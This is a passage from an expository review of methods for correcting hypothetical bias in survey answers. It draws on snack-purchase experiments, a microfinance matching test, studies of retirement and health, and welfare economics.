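The first condition, which statisticians call unconfoundedness, is that among settings with the same survey answers, whether a setting has the treatment is unrelated to what people would choose there. Shops charge more for things people like, so expensive snacks may sell well despite their price. This is not a problem if the survey answers already reflect how much people like each snack. But if a shop raises the price of ice cream during a heatwave and the survey took place in ordinary weather, the condition fails, because the extra demand affects both prices and sales but not the answers.

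The relation between answers and choices must also be the same with and without the treatment. For example, if 30% of respondents say they would buy a biscuit at 25 cents and 30% say they would buy a chocolate bar at 75 cents, real demand for the two should be equal on average. The bias can still vary with price. In the snack data, it was about 11 percentage points at 25 cents and 3 at 75 cents, but one line described the relation between answers and purchases at both prices.

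Some biases do break this condition. People who already live with one policy may describe their behaviour under it accurately but guess badly about the alternative. A question about a sales tax can also draw attention to a tax that shoppers would barely notice at the till. Bernheim and colleagues have revised the paper since 2021, and the new abstract describes a basic method that accounts for bias varying between conditions. This method has certain requirements when the treatment isn't random, and the abstract also describes variants for cases that don't meet them. The variants don't require the researcher to find a source of nearly random variation, such as a lottery.

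The answers used for a prediction must also resemble those the model was trained on. This is possible even at prices a shop has never charged. If a shop has only charged 75 cents, a popular snack at that price may get the same answers as a dull one at 25 cents. The shop can then use sales of the popular snack to predict sales of the dull one at the lower price. Without this overlap, the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating answers to sales, usually a straight line.

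Finally, the survey respondents should resemble the people who make the real choices, at least in how they answer hypothetical questions. Tastes may differ between settings, but the link between how people feel about an option and what they do must be similar.

This approach assumes that a survey can convey the choice. Respondents probably need only a photograph to judge a Snickers bar, but car buyers take test drives and talk to friends, which a survey can't reproduce. Bernheim and colleagues also mention switching from driving to public transport, which may change other parts of respondents' lives in ways they don't foresee when answering.

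A researcher can check the overlap using survey answers alone. The stability of the relation is harder to check, because testing it for an unobserved treatment would require the missing real choices. The identification problem of the $2 worker therefore remains even with real data, but instead of assuming the size of the bias, the researcher now assumes that the relation found in one place holds in another, which is often easier to defend.

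### The snack experiment

The data come from 365 people tested at Stanford between 2010 and 2012. Sessions were in mid-afternoon, when people tend to be hungry. Participants spent about half an hour on choices or ratings, then waited another half hour, during which they were not supposed to eat anything except a snack they received through the experiment. Each person did one kind of task, and most groups had about 30 people.

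Each of the 30 people in the real-choice group decided whether to buy each of the 189 snacks at both prices. The researchers then picked one of each person's 378 decisions at random and carried it out. People might not take a choice seriously when it has a 1 in 378 chance of counting. So another 35 people made mostly hypothetical choices, plus five clearly marked real ones at 75 cents, one of which would count.

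The group with the higher stakes bought slightly more often, by less than 2 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the difference has a standard error of 3.6 points in an earlier paper on the same data, *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2013), and the hypothetical bias at 75 cents was only about 3 points. The effect of the price is better evidence. It was half as large in the real-choice group as in the hypothetical one, so it is very unlikely that people were treating the two tasks as the same.

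The experiment also tested several remedies from survey design against real purchases. One group heard a cheap talk script. Another rated how likely they were to buy, and the researchers counted only "very likely" as a yes. A third rated how likely a typical undergraduate of their own gender was to buy, which removes the temptation to make oneself look good. A fourth stated the most they would pay for each snack. The table gives the estimated effect of the higher price, in percentage points, both when the answers are taken at face value and when they are the predictor in the regression. The real effect was −7.5 percentage points.

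| Hypothetical question | At face value | As a predictor | Correlation with real demand | Correlation with real price response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard yes or no | −15.9 | −7.9 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Cheap talk script | −18.8 | −8.3 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Own likelihood of buying | −12.9 | −6.3 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| A peer's likelihood of buying | −9.1 | −4.7 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Willingness to pay | −26.6 | −9.1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

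Cheap talk made the estimated price effect worse, although in other studies it lowers overstated values. These findings are compatible because a cheap-talk script can reduce the number of people who say yes and still leave respondents too sensitive to price. A remedy that works for one quantity may therefore not work for another.

Bernheim and colleagues think the question about peers, which looks like the best remedy, came within 2 points of the truth by accident. Answers about peers tracked real purchases less closely than standard answers did, and people who answer partly at random will seem less sensitive to price whether or not they exaggerate. The result also depends on counting only "very likely" as a yes. Other cut-offs gave worse estimates, and as with certainty follow-ups, researchers would need data on real purchases to know which cut-off to use.

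The standard question had the highest correlation with real demand, so none of the remedies seems to have made the answers more informative. But its lead over cheap talk is small and may partly reflect its larger sample, since two sessions of 28 people answered the standard question and only 28 people answered each alternative. With groups this small, chance differences between the people in them could also matter.

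Four of the five questions were more accurate when used as predictors than when their answers were taken at face value. The peer question was less accurate, with an error of 2.8 points as a predictor and 1.6 at face value.

To produce the predictor column, the researchers simulated a market in which each snack sells at only one price and popular snacks tend to cost more. They gave the higher price mainly to snacks that people had said they would pay a lot for, discarded the real purchases at the other price, and repeated this 10,001 times. The table shows the median estimates.

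In this market, a simple comparison of expensive and cheap snacks put the price effect at −2.5 points, because the popularity of the expensive snacks hid most of it. Adjusting for weight and seven nutrient measures barely helped, giving estimates of −2.8 and −3.0. Five versions of the trained model, which combined several kinds of answer, gave estimates from −7.1 to −8.1. The two closest to the truth, −7.5 and −7.7, used four kinds of hypothetical choice plus weight and nutrients. The researchers left willingness to pay out of these models because a real analyst would rarely see the information that sellers used to set prices.

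The result is impressive, but the simulated setting was fairly easy for the method. The imaginary seller set prices using one kind of hypothetical answer, and the model corrected for this using other hypothetical answers from the same pool of people. A real seller may know things that no survey respondent does. Bernheim and colleagues report similar conclusions under other pricing rules, such as one in which producers maximize profit and face random costs.

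The standard errors also understate the uncertainty because they don't account for which people took part. The real effect of −7.5 has a standard error of 0.4 if the 189 snacks are treated as a random sample. But the same 30 people made all the real purchases, and a different 30 might have been more or less sensitive to price.

### Predicting a price nobody has charged

Predicting choices under a new policy or price is harder because nobody has yet made a real choice under it. The researchers simulated this by training the model on purchases at only one of the two prices. Any method that learns from past price changes would fail here, since there have been none.

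| Predictors | Trained on 75-cent purchases | Trained on 25-cent purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hypothetical choice | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Willingness to pay | −7.8 | −14.7 |
| All hypothetical choices | −8.4 | −11.9 |
| The same, with weight and nutrients | −7.7 | −11.6 |
| The same, with squares and products | −8.5 | −14.0 |
| Detailed answers and ratings, with weight and nutrients | −9.3 | −13.1 |
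| The same, with squares and products | −9.0 | −7.3 |

The real effect is again −7.5. Training on the higher price worked well with every set of predictors. Training on the lower price worked with the standard hypothetical choice but did badly with willingness to pay, where the estimated effect was nearly twice the real one. That model predicts that 13% of people would buy at 75 cents, but 20% did. The estimate's standard error is only 1.6 points, so the real effect lies far outside the error bars.

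The cause is a lack of overlap between the values of the willingness-to-pay predictor at the two prices. This predictor is the share of people who named an amount at least as high as the price. At 25 cents the share was above half for nearly every snack, so a model trained on 25-cent purchases was fitted only to the upper part of the scale. At 75 cents the share was often much lower. The model extended a straight line into that lower range, where the true relation between the share and real purchases is flatter.

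We can recover the slopes by dividing each estimate by the difference in the raw answers. For the standard hypothetical choice, the slope is 0.52 in the 75-cent data and 0.53 in the 25-cent data, so it hardly matters which price the shop has charged. For willingness to pay, the slope is 0.29 in the 75-cent data and 0.55 in the 25-cent data, so a 26.6-point fall in the predictor gives a predicted fall in sales of either 7.8 or 14.7 points.

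Adding more predictors did not solve the problem. All five models with several predictors included willingness to pay, and four of them overstated the effect by more than half when trained on the lower price. The fifth gave an estimate of −7.3, but its standard error was about 3 points, so its accuracy may be due to chance.

An analyst could have predicted this problem without data on real purchases at the new price by plotting the answers for the two prices. The standard hypothetical choices overlap almost completely, while the willingness-to-pay answers do not. Checking that the relation is a straight line would not have been enough, because it is nearly straight in the range covered by the 25-cent data.

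The 2013 paper addressed the same problem. Bernheim and colleagues used statistical criteria to choose the predictors, drawing only on purchases at the observed price. When the observed price was 75 cents, their preferred model with two predictors forecast that demand would be 7.66 points higher at 25 cents. The actual increase was 7.50. Taking the stated choices at face value did worse than predicting no change, as did a conventional economic model built from differences in serving size. Both papers use the same purchases, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

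### A field test with matched loans

The other test took place on a microfinance website, where visitors lend small sums to borrowers who post a profile. Sponsors sometimes offer to match visitors' contributions to certain loans. The researchers wanted to know how much a match speeds up fundraising.

Researchers cannot answer this directly from the site's records, because sponsors choose loans with features that visitors also like. Matched loans might therefore raise money quickly even without the match. The sponsors' rules can combine a borrower's gender, region, line of business and other details, so adjusting for every combination is impossible.

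To obtain a ground truth, the researchers paid for matches themselves. From late October 2019 until their money ran out, they matched contributions to new loans of up to $1,000 whose identification numbers ended in zero. This produced 109 loans in the treatment group and 982 in the control group.

The hypothetical answers came from 833 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each saw 30 of 300 profiles from the site, some with the matching label added or removed. They guessed how fast each loan would raise money, rated how likely they and a typical user were to lend $25 to it, and picked ten loans to fund with imaginary money. They could earn $2 for correctly guessing the fundraising speed of a loan whose profile was unaltered, so part of the survey was not purely hypothetical.

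The researchers measured fundraising speed on a nearly logarithmic scale. An effect of 1 means that a loan raises roughly 2.7 times as much per day, at least if it would otherwise raise more than a few dollars.

| Method | Estimated effect of a match | Rough multiple of daily fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| Simple comparison of matched and unmatched loans | 2.55 | 13 |
| The same, adjusted for loan features | 3.10 to 3.21 | 22 to 25 |
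| Trained models, five versions | 0.90 to 1.63 | 2.5 to 5.1 |

The trained models are clearly better than the simple comparison, which statistical tests reject, while they reject none of the five trained estimates. But the tests don't show that the trained estimates are accurate, because the experimental estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.33, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, which means a match could do anything from nearly doubling daily fundraising to multiplying it by more than six.

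The trained estimates also have sampling error, with a bootstrap standard error of 0.26 for the version that gave 0.90. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.42, and any result from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 would have passed the test. A method that was wrong by 60% in either direction would have passed. The field test supports the claim that training removes much of the bias from the sponsors' choices, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a very good correction from a mediocre one.

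The respondents were also a poor match for the site's users, since fewer than a quarter had ever visited it. Bernheim and colleagues tried dropping respondents whose guesses about other loans ran in the opposite direction from what really happened. The estimates were then between 1.25 and 1.6, and a version with residual balancing gave 1.27 to 1.37. These are closer to the experimental estimate, but the error bars are so wide that the improvement may be partly chance.

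The trained models also estimated the effect of matching on the roughly 6.5% of loans that sponsors were already matching. The experiment could not measure this effect because the researchers had no way to remove those matches. The estimate was 0.23 in one version of the models and 0.69 in another, about half the effect on other loans or less. A plausible explanation is that loans that appeal to sponsors are likely to raise money without their help. If so, the site could raise more by steering sponsors toward less popular borrowers. But the difference is statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and no real choices are available to check it.

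### Averages and individuals

Bernheim and colleagues do not recommend the method when each setting consists of a single person. The regression uses only group averages, and the condition that the same answers lead to the same choices is far more plausible for groups than for individuals. Thirty people who look at a biscuit will include some who exaggerate and some who don't, and so will thirty who look at a chocolate bar.

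A model trained on many workers would predict what people who gave the same answers do on average, even though those people may value the commute differently. It would make the same prediction for a worker who values the commute at $2 as for one who gave the same answers but really values it at $6. An employer might use such a model to forecast how many workers would pay for a shuttle bus, but not which ones.

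They also advise against the method when the same person decides on both the treatment and the outcome. For example, someone who has already joined a pension plan may describe what they would have saved without it in a way that justifies joining.

Most earlier attempts to correct hypothetical answers statistically treated the individual as the unit of analysis. Researchers asked people hypothetical questions about one good, gave them real choices about it, and related how much each person exaggerated to characteristics such as income or education. This can show who exaggerates, but not how the exaggeration changes from one good to another. List and Shogren, who carried out several of these studies, stressed that the bias depends on the context and that such corrections don't reliably transfer. When the same people answer and then choose, their answers may also influence their choices.

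Averages over settings also hide errors. The correlation between individual snacks' hypothetical and real price responses was 0.44, so the standard answers explain only about 19% of the variation in real price response. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since one of 30 buyers changes a snack's demand by more than 3 percentage points. The trained models still predicted individual snacks' price responses better than methods based on weight and nutrients.

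In a simulation, a seller who used the trained predictions to price each snack also earned more. The size of that gain means little in practice, because the researchers had to assume that each snack cost the seller minus $1.25 to make the lower price best for half of the snacks. Tripling the price reduced sales so little that the higher price would otherwise have been best for most of them.

Training also requires data on real choices in many settings, which researchers often lack. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares five field studies of nudges, small changes meant to influence behaviour, with four styles of hypothetical scenario for each. The scenarios helped predict the direction of the real effects but did not reliably predict their size. A trained correction could in principle correct the size estimates, but five field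 studies are far too few to train one.

This would matter less if the relation between hypothetical answers and real choices learned in one area held in others. Bernheim and colleagues argued in 2013 that it might, because people judge very different things by a small number of motives. A model based on saltiness and crunchiness may predict demand for potato chips but will be useless for ice cream, while one based on how tasty people find each product is more likely to work for both. They expected ratings of social approval to apply even more widely, since approval means much the same whatever a person is buying. Nobody has properly tested whether these models work across areas. Both experiments trained and tested the model within a single area, and the 2021 paper lists the question as unexplored.

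One obstacle is that people may use the same rating scale differently for novels and for snacks. Measuring brain activity might avoid this problem, because it does not depend on how people report their feelings. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded people's neural responses to options while they were not making decisions, and trained models to relate these responses to choices. They then used the models to predict choices about new items and by new groups of people. It remains an open question whether a model trained on one kind of decision can predict another.

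## Studies that link survey answers to later behaviour

The snack experiment worked because the researchers could offer the real choice themselves, which they couldn't do with retirement or parenthood. Researchers can instead survey people about such decisions, wait, and see what the same people, or others like them, do. But circumstances change during the wait, so a gap between answer and action doesn't always mean that the answer was biased.

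### One model for both kinds of data

Records of real choices often leave a planner's main questions open. Longer trips usually cost more, so ticket sales don't easily show whether travellers mind the time or the fare, and nobody has yet chosen a service that doesn't exist. A survey can vary time and fare separately and describe new services, but its answers may be biased. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, fit one model to both sources. The utility of a way of travelling is

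$$U_{\text{real}} = \beta x + \alpha w + \varepsilon_{\text{real}} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{stated}} = \beta x + \gamma z + \varepsilon_{\text{stated}}$$

Here $x$ contains features such as time and cost, and the weights $\beta$ are the same in both equations. The term $\alpha w$ captures influences specific to real choices. The term $\gamma z$ captures survey bias and the appeal of services that exist only in the survey. Another parameter allows one source to be noisier than the other. The researchers find the values that make the real and stated choices jointly most probable. They then forecast with the first equation, adding only the terms for new services from the second.

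This approach can handle the $4 exaggeration in the commute example. If an employer has only ever charged $4 a day, payment records establish demand at that price, and a survey shows how demand changes at other prices. The model puts the exaggeration into $\gamma z$, which the forecast leaves out. But the forecast still depends on the shared $\beta$. If people give money half its usual weight in a survey but give time its full weight, a fixed bias term can't correct the difference. The noise parameter can't either, because it rescales every weight by the same factor.

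Morikawa and colleagues applied the model to a Japanese rail corridor where four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade cars. These trains cost no more than the others and were always full. The joint model predicted that having such cars on 13 trains a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, a rise of 5%.

An hour of travel was worth about 1,500 yen to a business traveller when estimated from real choices, 400 from stated choices, and 560 from the joint model. All these estimates are imprecise, so the gap between real and stated choices could be due to chance. However, the paper's fit statistics imply that forcing the two sources to share the same weights worsened the fit by an amount that chance alone would produce only about once in 400 times. That calculation treats all the answers as independent, although many came from the same people, so it overstates the evidence against shared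 weights. *Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular shortcut for joint estimation because the shortcut also assumes independence.

The model reproduced existing ridership almost exactly, but this doesn't test the forecast, because constants fitted to the real choices guarantee the match. Testing the forecast would require ridership figures from after the upgrade. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) presents a broader framework that also uses travellers' subjective ratings of a service.

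### What an honest yes or no can show

Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, asks how much researchers could learn from stated intentions if people answered as well as possible. Suppose each person knows the true chance that they will do something, and says they will do it if that chance is above 50%. If everyone has a 51% chance of working next year, everyone says they will work but only about half do, so the survey looks badly wrong even though nobody exaggerated.

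Among people who say yes, between 50% and 100% should therefore follow through. Among those who say no, between 0% and 50% should do it anyway. If a share $s$ of people say yes, the share who will act lies between

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In a US survey from 1970, 40.5% of women intended to have more children, and 34.0% had another within five years. The demographers Westoff and Ryder treated the difference as an overestimate that needed explaining. By Manski's formula, honest and well-informed answers are consistent with anywhere from 20% to 70% of the women having another child in that time.

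Some answers fail even this lenient test. In 1973, researchers asked young Americans who had recently left high school what they expected to be doing a year later. Among the men, 80% of those who expected to work did so, as did 42% of those who did not expect to, and both figures are within the bounds. But only 16% of the men who expected to take vocational courses took any, and only 41% of the women in the 1970 survey who intended to have a child within two years had one. An event that disrupts many people's plans at once, such as a recession, could push results outside the bounds even if every forecast was sound, but Manski saw no obvious event of this kind that would explain the school leavers' results.

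The bounds are always 50 percentage points apart, which is too wide for most purposes. Manski proposes asking people for the probability that they will act. If they know their own chances, the average answer equals the share who will act. Manski (2004) later argued that economists studying decisions under uncertainty should combine choice data with these self-reported probabilities.

### Using answers to sort people

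Stated probabilities can be useful even if they are inaccurate. In *SeaTE*, Giustinelli and Shapiro (2024) asked older American workers how likely they were to be working in two and four years under different states of health, and the answers predicted later work. In a 2018 version of the study, workers put their chance of working in two years 28.5 percentage points higher in high health than in low health. Giustinelli and Shapiro also warned that records of behaviour can exaggerate the effect of health if less healthy workers tend to retire earlier for other reasons.

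*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) addresses both problems by using survey answers to sort people by hidden traits. The invented figures below show how this works.

| | Committed workers | Reluctant workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 50% | 50% |
| Share who fall ill | 10% | 30% |
| Stated chance of stopping work, if healthy | 5% | 30% |
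| Stated chance of stopping work, if ill | 20% | 70% |
| Real chance of stopping work, if healthy | 10% | 30% |
| Real chance of stopping work, if ill | 20% | 50% |

Illness actually raises the chance of stopping work by 10 percentage points for committed workers and 20 for reluctant ones, an average of 15. The estimated average is 27.5 points from the survey answers alone and about 24 from the records alone. The estimate from records is too high because three quarters of the workers who fall ill are reluctant, and reluctant workers stop more often anyway. A researcher with both sources can use the answers to tell the two groups apart, compare ill and healthy workers within each group, and average the results. This gives the correct 15 points, even though two of the four stated probabilities were wrong.

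Let $D$ be 1 if a person is out of work and 0 otherwise, $X$ the person's health, and $P$ their set of stated probabilities. The share who would be out of work if everyone had health $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = \int E[D \mid X = x,\, P = p]\; dF_P(p)$$

The expectation is the share out of work among people with health $x$ who gave the answers $p$. The integral averages these shares using $F_P$, the distribution of answers in the whole population, not just among people with health $x$. The effect of poor health is $\mu$ for poor health minus $\mu$ for good health.

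The formula is correct under three conditions. One is that, among people with the same hidden traits, falling ill must be unrelated to what they would do, whether they were sick or healthy.

The second condition is invertibility, which means that people with different traits must give different sets of answers. The researcher doesn't need to know how the traits produce the answers. If every worker in the commute example adds $4, the $2 worker answers like a $6 worker and the $6 worker like a $10 worker, so their answers still differ. If only the $2 worker adds $4, both give the same answers and the method fails.

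The third condition, overlap, is that every set of answers found in the population occurs both among people in poor health and among people in good health. If no committed worker ever fell ill, the records could not show what such a worker would do when ill.

Unlike the method that treats hypothetical answers as predictors, this one lets the relation between answers and choices differ between the two states of health. But it does not allow for response noise, because it requires answers to depend on the traits alone. Even rounding limits what the data can show. Méango and colleagues prove that when respondents only pick a range, such as 20–40%, and no further assumptions are made, linked data narrow the possible values of $\mu(x)$ only if, for some range, everyone with health $x$ who picked it made the same decision. In the retirement data, at least half of respondents put their chance of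 working in good health at 100%, so that answer alone cannot distinguish among them.

### When the survey and the records cover different people

Researchers often can't link a survey to records of the same people, and may prefer not to, because answering questions about a decision can influence it. In the example, a survey would show that a quarter of ill workers are committed, and separate records would show that 42.5% of ill workers stopped, but neither would show which ones stopped.

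If the ill workers who stopped were all reluctant workers, then 57% of ill reluctant workers stopped and no ill committed workers did. The two groups are equally large in the whole population, so the population figure for ill health would be 28%. At the other extreme, every ill committed worker stopped, along with 23% of the ill reluctant ones, and the figure would be 62%. The true figure is 35%, but the data allow anything between these extremes. The same reasoning puts the figure for good health between 17% and 21%, so the effect of illness is between 7 and 45 percentage points.

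Méango and colleagues derive such bounds for any distribution of answers. They weight each set of answers by its frequency in the population divided by its frequency among people with health $x$. They get the lower bound by assuming that the people who stopped had the smallest weights, and the upper bound by assuming that they had the largest.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. The effect could be 45 points only if, among ill workers, the committed stopped more often than the reluctant. Assuming that this does not happen among either ill or healthy workers lowers the upper limit to 24 points. Researchers can also compare people within groups identified in both the survey and the records, such as men and women, or use a variable that has no direct effect on the decision. In a simulation by Méango and colleagues, records alone left a range 50 points wide for one state of health. Adding gender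 and a survey not linked to the records narrowed it to 33 points, and further assumptions narrowed it to 8.

### Poor health and work after 50

Méango and colleagues apply the method to the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews about 20,000 Americans every two years. In 2016, some respondents stated their chances of working in two years, both if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 interviews recorded their actual health and work. The researchers include people aged 50 to 65 who were working or looking for work in 2016, and they count both "fair" and "poor" ratings as poor health.

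Of the people whose health was poor in 2018, 15% were already out of work in 2016, compared with 7% of the others. Their earlier estimates of their chances of working were also about 5 to 7 percentage points lower in every scenario, so the answers do contain information about who was likely to leave work.

The table shows the estimated effect of poor health on the chance of being out of work, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

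| Age in 2016 | Stated answers | Actual choices | Actual choices, sorted by answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 50–65 | 24.2 (0.9) | 15.8 (1.5) | 13.8 (4.2) |
| 50–59 | 24.0 (1.0) | 18.2 (1.7) | 16.3 (5.1) |
| 60–65 | 24.9 (1.7) | 10.8 (3.1) | 11.6 (9.2) |

Sorting people by their answers lowers the overall estimate by only 2 points, while taking the answers literally raises it by more than 8. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias matters more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy workers, provided that the answers capture those differences. The sorted estimates use about 880 people, so a larger correction remains possible. For people over 60, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 30 points, which includes zero and the stated effect.

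Respondents' predictions were accurate for good health, the more familiar case for most of them. On average, they put their chance of being out of work at 14.3%, close to the 15.2% estimated from actual choices. For poor health, they put it at 38.5%, more than the estimated 31.0%. The gap was wider among people over 60, who put it at 53.6%, compared with an estimated 36.2%.

Hypothetical bias may not explain all of this gap. A respondent who hears "fair or poor health" may picture a serious illness, while many people in that category in 2018 may have had milder problems. But people who have stopped working may describe their health as worse than it is to justify stopping, which would inflate the estimates from actual choices and make the bias look smaller.

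Méango and colleagues then analysed the data as if they could not link the two sources. With gender as the only common variable, the 95% confidence region for the effect ran from about 4 to 23 points, which excludes zero and narrowly excludes the stated effect. Adding two assumptions raised the lower end to 11 points, but one of them, that health in 2016 has no direct effect on work in 2018, is doubtful.

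### Choosing questions by how well they predict

Researchers who want to predict behaviour can choose between survey questions by testing which ones predict it best. Cavaillé, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Say?*, randomly assigned about 3,900 Americans to one of four versions of a survey on ten policy proposals. Two versions used rating scales. The other two used quadratic voting, in which respondents spend a budget of 100 credits on votes for or against the proposals. One vote on a proposal takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9, so nobody can vote strongly on every proposal.

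At the end of the survey, respondents decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. The researchers also had official records of who voted in the 2016 presidential election. For each version of the survey, they trained models to predict donations and turnout from respondents' answers and characteristics such as age and party.

Quadratic voting best predicted donations, while rating scales best predicted turnout. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that rating scales let strong partisans give extreme answers on every issue, and that strong partisans are more likely to vote. If so, rating scales predict turnout better because they reflect party loyalty, even if they measure people's policy priorities less well.

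Donations and turnout were both hard to predict, and the differences between question types are probably small by comparison. Assigning everyone a 59% chance of donating, the overall share who donated, would give an average squared error of about 0.242, and none of Cavaillé and colleagues' donation models had an error below 0.248. For turnout, assigning everyone the overall rate gives an error of about 0.228, and their best model's error was 0.222. Neither result shows how well the answers predict later behaviour, because the survey took place in October 2018, almost two years after the election, and respondents donated at the end of the survey.

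### Linked records and experiments

Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014), in *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments: Is it a problem?*, tracked 148 Sydney motorists by GPS for five weeks, then for another five weeks in which driving cost them real money, with charges that depended on distance, speeding and time of day. The same motorists also answered a survey about how they would respond to such charges. Between one in five and one in two showed hypothetical bias, depending on how it was defined.

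These shares probably include a good deal of noise. One definition counted a motorist as biased if a model fitted to the survey gave less than a 50% chance to what that person did. Even if the model were perfect and every motorist had a 70% chance of doing what it predicted, 30% would do something else and count as biased. Half of the motorists also took the survey after the driving study, so their answers may describe what they had just done.

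Linked records and experiments show similar patterns. In the retirement study, people's survey answers overstated the effect of poor health by about half compared with their actual choices. In the snack experiment, the effect of price was roughly twice as large in survey answers as in real choices. But in transport, both kinds of study often find that surveys understate the value of time. Fifer and colleagues reviewed four comparisons of surveys with real travel, and the value of time tended to be higher in real travel.

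Experiments measure hypothetical bias more clearly, because one group can face the same choice at the same moment with real consequences. But Fifer and colleagues note that such experiments are practical only for certain goods, such as cheap consumer products. Linked records cover much larger decisions, but they mix hypothetical bias with changes in circumstances, differences between the people who end up in each situation, and mismatches between the question and the event.

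These studies also rarely provide a ground truth for the effect of a change. In the study of matched loans, researchers could check their trained models against matches they had assigned. Nobody can assign poor health at random, so the 13.8-point estimate has no such check. Méango and colleagues caution that the estimate's closeness to the one from actual choices does not validate the assumptions behind it.

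## Whether choices show what people truly prefer

Most of the corrections described so far count as successful when they match real choices. That is the right test for a shop forecasting its sales, but less clearly so for anyone who wants to know what would be good for people, because one person's real choices can conflict.

Suppose an office worker orders an apple after lunch for delivery at four o'clock. At four she is hungry and swaps it for a chocolate bar, and that evening she regrets the swap. If a researcher had asked her after lunch what she would eat at four, she would have said the apple. A model trained on four o'clock purchases would change this answer to the chocolate bar. The new answer predicts her behavior better, but economists and psychologists disagree about whether it is closer to what she truly prefers.

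Hunger affects snack choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers chose unhealthy snacks more often if they decided in the late afternoon than if they decided just after lunch. How hungry people are today is hardly a reason to eat something different next week. Bernheim and colleagues ran their snack experiment in mid-afternoon, so a correction trained on its purchases may partly reflect the time of day.

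### Choice as the standard

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard of welfare and offer a rule for cases where choices conflict. They separate the options themselves from circumstances that may affect a choice but have no bearing on how good the options are, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. Option $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

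$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in } G \text{ where } X \text{ contains } x \text{ and } y$$

Here $X$ is the set of options on offer, $d$ is the circumstances, and $C(X,d)$ is the options the person is willing to choose. The set $G$ contains the situations that the analyst accepts as a guide to welfare.

In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. If we treat the two groups as one person, the mug is unambiguously better than $3 and worse than $8, but the rule does not rank it against $5. A survey correction that aimed at a single "true" value would be more precise than the choices justify.

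The rule never produces a circular ranking. A circular ranking of A, B and C would require a person who never chose B when A was available, never chose C when B was, and never chose A when C was, and that person could choose nothing when offered all three. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs, and that when people's inconsistencies are small, the results are close to those of ordinary welfare economics.

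Economists usually respect people's choices because they think choices reveal goals. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices can guide policy simply because the person made them. This approach avoids having to separate goals from errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be done from behaviour alone.

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, many American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Their stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes while misunderstanding the options and that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from a simple test of what the person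 knew, or from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when cues linked to the drug are present, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to what the person prefers.

By this standard, neither the apple nor the chocolate bar is better for the office worker, because she chose each over the other. Her regret doesn't show which is better unless it comes from something she overlooked, such as the headache that chocolate gives her. One could argue that the lunchtime choice should count because temptation had not yet distorted it, or that the four o'clock choice should count because people only appreciate food properly when they are about to eat it. Asking her at breakfast which choice she would like to count would not help, since her answer would be another choice made in advance.

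This caution limits the rule's usefulness. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful" when choices conflict, and conflicting choices are the main reason for wanting a rule. The rule's results also depend on which circumstances the analyst treats as irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about this, but say that their framework at least makes the source of the disagreement clear.

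Another problem arises when people care about the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who would be happiest if someone else decided to give her all of a sum of money. If Norma has to decide, she feels responsible and splits the money equally. Asking whether she would rather leave the decision to someone else doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for that choice too. In Lee's donation experiment, some of the 29.7% who gave away real money may likewise have preferred that nobody had asked. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes using people's reports of their well-being to describe the states of mind that each outcome produces, and their choices to find out which of those states they prefer.

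### A preference beneath the errors

Many behavioural economists think that people have consistent preferences but fail to act on them because of errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences purification. According to Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, a bad decision is one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

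In some cases, choices clearly fail to show what people prefer. Some energy suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is safe to assume they would rather pay less.

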